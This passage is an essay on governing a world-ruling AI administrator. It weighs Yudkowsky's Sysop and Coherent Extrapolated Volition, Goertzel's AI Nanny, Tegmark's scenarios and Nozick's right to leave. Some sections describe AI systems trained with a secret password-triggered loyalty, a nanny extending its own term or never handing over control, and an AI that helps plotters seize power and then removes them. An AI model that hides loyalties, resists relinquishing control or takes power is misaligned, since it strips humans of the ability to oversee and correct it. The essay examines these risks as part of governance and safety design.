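| A man aims a laser at his neighbour's house, and the Sysop blocks it | He loses an option, and his neighbour is safer | The neighbour is no longer at his mercy, but both are at the Sysop's | Neither of them voted on the rule | The neighbour no longer has to defend himself |
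| A man has a conscious victim in a private simulation, and the Sysop frees her | He loses an option, and she gains nearly everything | She escapes a master with total power over her | She gets a say only if the law treats her as a person | She can start to live her own life |
| A woman wants to take a risk that could kill her | Stopping her is a clear loss | She needs permission, even if she always gets it | Stopping her puts another's judgement in place of hers | A secret rescue would make the risk fake |
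| A woman is content in every way but hates being supervised | She has lost little or nothing | Her complaint is justified | She can't vote to end the supervision | Her own projects may matter as much as before |

Every state already forbids shooting at the neighbours, as the Sysop does with the laser. But a state mostly punishes people after they break a law, while the Sysop makes the law impossible to break. This is an improvement when the law is good, but disobeying a bad law can be valuable. Americans who hid escaped slaves were breaking federal law, and a Sysop enforcing that law would have stopped all of them.

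Few people would defend an owner who abuses the people in his simulation, but the Sysop can find his victims only by inspecting everyone's hardware, including that of billions of people who have done nothing wrong. Republican theorists also have reason to object to an owner who treats his simulated people well, because those people are not free while he can delete them whenever he likes. These theorists should therefore want the Sysop to limit every creator's power over the minds he makes. But the Sysop has the same power over the creators, and there is nobody above it to impose a limit.

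Suppose the woman who wants to take a fatal risk is a climber who refuses a rope. John Stuart Mill thought a person's own mistakes do less harm than letting others force him to do what they think is good for him, and Yudkowsky's respect for individual choice also favors letting her climb. Immortality gives her more to lose, however. If each climb has a one in a million chance of killing her and she climbs every week, she has an even chance of dying within about 13,000 years. That risk hardly matters to someone who expects to live to 80, but it would cut short a life that might have lasted millions of years.

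Suppose an uploaded woman asks to climb with a real risk of death. The administrator could make her wait a month before her first climb, in case the wish was a passing mood, and still leave the decision to her. But to grant her request, it would have to be willing to let her die, because she would be taking no real risk if it secretly planned to catch her or kept a saved copy of her against her wishes.

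Yudkowsky's invisible interface would help someone who dislikes feeling governed, but not the woman in the last case, who objects to being governed at all. He weighed frustration like hers against that of people in hell polises, which obviously outweighs it. But if only frustration mattered, the Sysop could solve the problem more easily by editing her mind so that she no longer objected. She would be right to consider that much worse than the supervision. Letting her leave would be a better remedy, if there were somewhere for her to go.

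### Three degrees of intrusion

Administrators could differ a lot in how much they interfere. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes several possible futures with superintelligence. In one, a "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to stop anyone from creating another superintelligence. In another, a "protector god" tries to make people happy while preserving their feeling that they control their own lives, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. In a third, a "benevolent dictator" runs society openly and enforces strict rules, which most people think are good for them.

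They would probably handle the four cases as follows.

| Case | Gatekeeper | Protector god | Benevolent dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | Does nothing | Arranges for the laser to break | Forbids it openly |
| Simulated victim | Does nothing | Arranges for the program to fail | Forbids it openly |
| Fatal risk | Does nothing | Might arrange a lucky escape | Allows or forbids it by a known rule |
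| Hatred of supervision | Watches only for rival superintelligences | Keeps her from finding out | Tells her that she has to live with it |

The gatekeeper itself restricts people the least. They can't build a superintelligence or become one, but they keep their elections, and their work still matters because nobody is doing it for them. However, the gatekeeper doesn't protect them from one another. A tyrant could conquer half the world, and the owner of the simulation could go on torturing his victim. Someone who wants freedom from interference by anyone, not just the administrator, might be much worse off than under a stricter ruler.

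A benevolent dictator, by contrast, can protect people from almost every private threat, but it takes over most of the decisions they could have made together and can make their work unnecessary. At least its subjects know who governs them and what the rules are. The Sysop is between the gatekeeper and the benevolent dictator, since it governs openly but is supposed to enforce only a few rules.

People under the protector god still feel free, but it undermines much of the freedom they think they have. They think their parliament ended a war when the administrator did. They can't contest its decisions because they don't know it made any. It also has to let some preventable disasters happen, since a world without accidents would reveal its existence. The woman who hates supervision would probably be happiest under this ruler, even though she would have more reason to object to it than to either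 of the others.

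## Who sets the rules and what could limit the administrator

The administrator's goals determine whether people end up with a gatekeeper, a protector god or a dictator. The founders could set those goals by writing down their own values. The inhabitants could vote on the goals for as long as the administrator lasts. Or the administrator could begin by working out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, an approach Yudkowsky calls Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

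### A list written by the founders

The simplest source of rules is a list, but anything the founders leave off it is at risk. Yudkowsky imagines that people care about 245 things and that programmers copy ten of them into a machine. Even if the copies are perfect, the machine may sacrifice any amount of the other 235 for slightly more of the ten. For example, a machine whose list includes safety but not liberty could lock people up to protect them.

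The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, preferred a few very abstract values. He most favoured maximising happiness, growth and choice, where growth means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He admitted that happiness and growth alone would probably not keep the human race going, because other minds could make better use of its matter. Adding choice gives people's wishes some weight. But when two wills conflict, his machine favours whichever leads to more happiness and growth, so the woman in the scenario could lose her share to many happier minds.

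Goertzel expected abstract principles to survive better than detailed ones when an AI repeatedly rewrites itself, though he said nobody would know until people could experiment. Even if he is right, somebody still has to decide how to weigh happiness against choice.

Yudkowsky's main objection to founders' lists is about fairness. He imagines advising religious terrorists who are building a superintelligence and honestly fear getting it wrong. He wouldn't want them to write their own creed into it, so he concludes that he shouldn't write in his.

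### Continuing votes

Bostrom allows a singleton's inhabitants, or their elected representatives, to decide its goals. The main advantage of voting is that people can correct a mistake after living with it, but Yudkowsky worries that they often vote for things they would reject if they understood them better.

Votes can also contradict one another even when every voter is perfectly clear. Suppose three groups of two billion people disagree about Jupiter.

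| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Leave it alone | Build homes | Build a computer |
| Group 2 | Build homes | Build a computer | Leave it alone |
| Group 3 | Build a computer | Leave it alone | Build homes |

An administrator that obeyed every vote could still determine some outcomes by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose two thirds of voters would rather leave Jupiter alone than build homes, two thirds would rather build homes than a computer, and two thirds would rather build a computer than leave Jupiter alone. If the first vote is between leaving Jupiter alone and building homes, leaving it alone wins but then loses to the computer. If the first vote is between homes and the computer, homes win but then lose to leaving Jupiter alone.

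### What humanity would want

Extrapolation starts from the difference between what someone asks for and what they want. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the wish for box B Fred's "volition", because Fred would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent Extrapolated Volition applies this idea to everybody:

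1. The AI builds a model of each living person's mind.
2. It estimates what each would decide if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish they were, and had grown up further alongside everyone else.
3. It looks for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree.
4. It acts on those wishes, perhaps by replacing itself with something else.

The AI also has to track how reliable each estimate is. "Spread" means a person's future wish is hard to predict. "Muddle" means the person's wishes contradict each other. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the actual person. An AI that ignored distance might act on a person's behalf for reasons that person could never understand.

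Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. With made-up strengths of 1 and 8, for instance, the weighted totals would be 60 and 80.

Yudkowsky also thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. For example, an 80% chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, is a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying it all but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it. Before publishing the essay, he decided that these weighting rules might not belong in the starting program, since requiring broad agreement could make a bad program too hard to replace.

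**Whose wishes count?** The AI would begin with the wishes of the billions of humans alive at the time, who could then decide whether to include chimpanzees. Future people and animals would depend on the goodwill of present humans. Yudkowsky warned that if 80% of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might let anyone with a computer create minds and torture them, since the rule would not harm that majority. They might also exclude the other 20% from later decisions.

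He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because choosing the rights would amount to taking over the world. His position is consistent but hard to accept, because possible victims who don't exist yet have no vote, and a process that could approve of torturing them is not obviously fairer than one in which the programmers forbid it.

Goertzel had raised a related problem a few months earlier, about Yudkowsky's plan to base an AI on the qualities people wish they had. The result might depend on how different people's wishes were combined, and most people might wish to keep beliefs that Goertzel thought harmful, such as belief in God. The AI could consider what wiser people would wish, but then it would need a standard of wisdom. In the later essay, Yudkowsky proposes starting with a person's present idea of wisdom, asking how that idea would change with more knowledge, and repeating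 the process. This avoids a circular definition, but different starting points could still lead to different answers.

Yudkowsky gives reasons to hope that people's extrapolated wishes will converge. Some disagreements are about facts, and more knowledge would settle them. Hatred also tends to cancel out when two groups hate each other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. But hatred cancels out only if the groups are about equally strong. If 95% of people hate the other 5%, the outcome depends on whether extrapolation removes that hatred.

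If no agreement emerges, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down, rather than guess. This is a sensible rule for a laboratory, but it leaves the world without the protection the administrator was meant to provide. Yudkowsky would let the programmers try perhaps three reasonable definitions of what humanity wants. He thought trying sixteen would look too much like searching for an answer they already preferred.

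**Who checks the result?** The programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. The programmers may switch the AI off until it starts irrevocably, but they may not steer it. A good future might still horrify the judge. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the America of 2000 to someone from 1800, who might have been appalled by interracial marriage.

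Suppose that half of all possible results are good, and that the judge rejects 90% of the bad ones but also half of the good ones. A result that the judge approves then has an 83% chance of being good, up from 50% without the judge. If bad results look as attractive as good ones, perhaps because the machine has learned what judges like, the judge's approval does not make a result more likely to be good.

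The AI could also do harm just by predicting people's behavior, because accurate predictions might require simulations so detailed that they are people themselves. Yudkowsky thought that avoiding such simulations might make the predictions less accurate or bias them.

These difficulties don't make extrapolation worse than the other two sources, since a list can omit something essential and voters can choose something they will regret. But extrapolation is the hardest to check, because nobody can ask the improved version of Fred whether the AI got him right. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to be temporary. Direct voting could replace it as people's actual choices came closer to what they would want on reflection.

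### A small group at the keyboard

All of this assumes that the people with access to the machine are trying to be fair. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a few people could use AI to seize power. The leader of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal only to that leader. Someone could also train systems with a secret loyalty, and other institutions might come to rely on those systems without noticing it. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to the systems best at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

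The programmer Jordan Fisher explains in *Liberty by Design* (2025) that open loyalty matters because an organisation that runs entirely on obedient machines has no people who might refuse or report its orders. Most soldiers would refuse to fire on civilians, and office workers sometimes refuse illegal orders or report them to the public.

A secret loyalty would be most dangerous in the Sysop scenario, because the first administrator may never be replaced. Suppose one engineer trains it to obey anyone who gives a certain 128-bit password. Inspectors trying a billion passwords a second would need about 10²² years to try all of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Watching the system behave well would never reveal the password either, so they would have to find the loyalty by examining how the system works or how the engineer trained it.

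The founders would do less harm by keeping extra matter for themselves than by keeping the power to change the rules. If they secretly kept a tenth of the Solar System, everyone else would still have nine tenths of an equal share, but with power over the rules they could take the rest whenever they liked.

A fair-minded team could also face pressure from its own members. In the discussion under *What I Think, If Not Why*, one reader asked what would happen if an insider threatened to expose the project unless the others added his favourite rule. Another suggested that a programmer who cared enough about the outcome might kill to stop the team from getting it wrong.

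People who seize power through AI might not end up in charge either. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that they have to trust the AI and can't easily use other humans to control it. An AI with its own aims could help them remove everyone who might have stopped it, then remove the people it had helped.

Spreading the work among rival groups would make a coup harder. If several governments insisted on inspecting the training, no single person could add a goal unnoticed. The governments might still agree to favour their own citizens or officials.

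### Limits on what it may do

Even with honest founders, people might want to restrict the administrator in case its goals turn out to be slightly wrong.

**A short list of enforced rules** protects ordinary life from meddling, and leaving something off it does less damage than leaving something off a list of goals. An administrator that only enforces a ban on violence has no reason to sacrifice liberty or music for some greater good, so people can pursue those things themselves.

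The rules could be mistaken. Yudkowsky guessed that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. If each rule independently had a 30% chance of being wrong, a list of ten would have about a 3% chance of being entirely right, and a list of three about a 34% chance. A shorter list contains fewer mistakes but leaves more kinds of harm unpunished. Three rules could also have the effect of thousands if words like "violence" were interpreted broadly enough.

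**Several independent interpreters** could stop the administrator from choosing whichever reading of the rules suits it. Suppose that five separately built systems must all agree before it may use force, and that each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that all five are corrupt is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is corrupt is 41%, and one is enough to block the rescue of a torture victim. Letting a majority decide would stop a single corrupt system from blocking the rescue, but it would also make wrongful force more likely. If all five learned from the same faulty data, neither voting rule would help much.

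**A fixed term** limits how long people must live with a mistake. Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a powerful but limited system that would keep things on Earth under control while people decided what kind of singularity they wanted. His paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* describes it as mildly superhuman, with powers of surveillance. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, it could delay the singularity until a set date, until certain conditions were met, or forever.

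A fixed end date for the nanny's term is clear but might be wrong. If the term is 50 years and the research takes 60, the nanny retires ten years too early. A condition such as "when people know how to do this safely" adjusts to events, but somebody has to judge whether it has been met. If the nanny is the judge, it can extend its term indefinitely by saying the condition hasn't been met.

Goertzel's 2004 essay described a similar system, the "Singularity Steward", which might scan people's brains to detect dangerous research and, in extreme cases, alter the brains of researchers determined to launch a singularity of their own. A steward with that power could also use it to keep anyone from wanting its term to end.

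The nanny is designed to hand control to another AI at a predetermined time. A machine would therefore still be in charge afterward, and it could be worse than the nanny. According to LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that building a safe nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly AI. Goertzel thought a stable system only slightly more intelligent than humans would be much easier to build than one that keeps improving itself. He is probably right, but the nanny would still have to understand "keep people safe" and "hand over power" as its builders meant them. If it misunderstood the second instruction, it might never give up control.

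**A power of amendment** lets citizens correct the founders' mistakes, including ones nobody could have noticed at the start. It could fail if a majority used it against a minority, if someone created enough loyal minds to win the vote, or if the administrator talked people out of using it.

Making it easier to suspend the administrator's policies than to expand its powers could help here too. For example, 10% of citizens might be able to suspend a new policy for a year, while the administrator would need the support of 80% to gain a new power. But a hostile 10% could then obstruct many policies, and a year might be too long to suspend a defence against an urgent danger.

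### The right to leave

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed another limit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought utopia should be a framework for many communities, because no single way of life suits everyone. People could found whatever communities they liked, including very strict ones, as long as nobody had to join and everyone could leave. A central authority would settle disputes between communities and stop them from holding people captive.

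The freedom to leave protects variety and restrains local rulers, who would lose their subjects if they treated them badly. It also suits a minimal administrator, because communities under Sysop skins could ban money or music without the Sysop having to decide whether this was wise, since anyone who objected could leave.

An upload could leave her community by having her file sent elsewhere, but whoever runs the community's hardware could stop her, for instance by resetting her to the day before she first thought of leaving. The operator could also let her go but keep a copy, who would remain under the operator's control. To protect her right to leave, the administrator would need a way to communicate directly with every mind and a record of every copy. She would also need physical resources to keep running after she left.

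Suppose the administrator manages all this, and a thousand uploads found a strict community. They create a million children and design their minds so that leaving never appeals to them. Every year the administrator asks each child in private whether they want to leave, and every child says no. Nobody has broken the rule, but it hasn't protected the children, who may need it most.

Nozick noticed a milder version of the problem when he wrote that children must somehow learn what alternatives exist, even if their community would rather they didn't. In the thought experiment behind his framework, people imagine ideal worlds, and the inhabitants may leave to imagine worlds of their own. He excluded worlds whose inhabitants want to stay only because the person who imagined the world stipulated it, but a community of uploads could build such a world.

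The administrator has several possible responses:

- It could accept the children's answers. Whoever designs a mind could then abolish its right to leave in practice.
- It could count how many people leave. But nobody leaves a delightful community either, so a rate of zero doesn't distinguish contentment from design.
- It could require every child to visit other communities. The parents could design children who find every other place disgusting.
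- It could forbid parents to design a mind that can't want to leave. They could instead make the children terrified of strangers, or so devoted to their families that going would be unbearable.

Only the last response deals with the cause. To apply it, the administrator must decide how much attachment is too much, because ordinary parents also raise children to love home and fear certain strangers. If 5% of the children in one town eventually leave, and only one in a million in another, the administrator must judge whether the second town is unusually happy or unusually manipulative. It would need to estimate what the children would want if they had grown up differently. This is a small version of extrapolated volition and has the same difficulties.

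Yudkowsky met the same problem when he considered giving every person their own wish. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult, so an AI that followed only the baby's wishes might turn it into something that never grew up in any human sense. He suggested that humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require every other mind to grow into that range before making its own choices. The idea is reasonable, but it would let the administrator decide what counts as a normal childhood.

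The administrator could try to avoid the problem by ignoring how communities raise their members. Suppose that 1% of people in open communities join closed ones in each generation, that nobody born in a closed community ever leaves, and that all communities have children at the same rate. If everyone starts in an open community, most of the population will be in closed ones after 69 generations. The administrator would then be letting the right to leave slowly disappear.

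Banning only the most extreme designs would require fewer judgements than a compulsory curriculum, but it would still require inspecting how people make new minds, everywhere and permanently. So a right that looks like a single simple rule can't stay simple once people can design their children.

### Can anything hold it to its limits?

Each of these limits could be part of what the administrator wants, or someone else could have the power to enforce it.

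| Limit | Built into its goals | Enforced by others |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of rules | It wants to enforce these rules and no others | Its machines refuse orders that go beyond the list |
| Right to leave | It wants to let people go | Communities have ships and defences that it can't overcome |
| Several interpreters | It wants to follow their rulings | They control the machines it needs |
| Fixed term | It wants to stop on the date | Someone else can switch it off |
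| Power of amendment | It wants to obey the vote | Citizens can change its code without its help |

A limit built into the system's goals works even when nobody is watching, and a system whose goal is to stop after 50 years will not look for a way around the date. But because the limit is itself one of the goals, it can't protect against bad goals. If the builders made a mistake, nobody can make the system do what they intended.

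Limits that others enforce provide that insurance only if the others are strong enough. Goertzel suggested that his steward could depend on humans for its survival. If people ran its power stations, for instance, they could shut it down by walking out, at least until robots could do their jobs. In a world of uploads, people instead depend on the administrator, since they need its hardware to think.

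By definition, nothing outside a singleton can overrule it. If a community's ships and defences were too strong for the administrator, there would be no singleton. But the administrator could be only one part of the singleton, with power divided as it is between a president, a parliament and the courts. Fisher proposes that legislatures and courts use their own AI to oversee an executive that also uses AI, since human overseers alone would be too slow and too weak.

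Suppose three equally capable systems each control a third of the machines, and any two can defeat the third. If each has an independent 10% chance of going bad, the chance that at least two do is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single administrator. The advantage disappears if all three share a flaw, or if they find they can get more by dividing the Solar System among themselves than by restraining one another. They would also have to stay about equally strong, so each would need the others' consent before improving itself.
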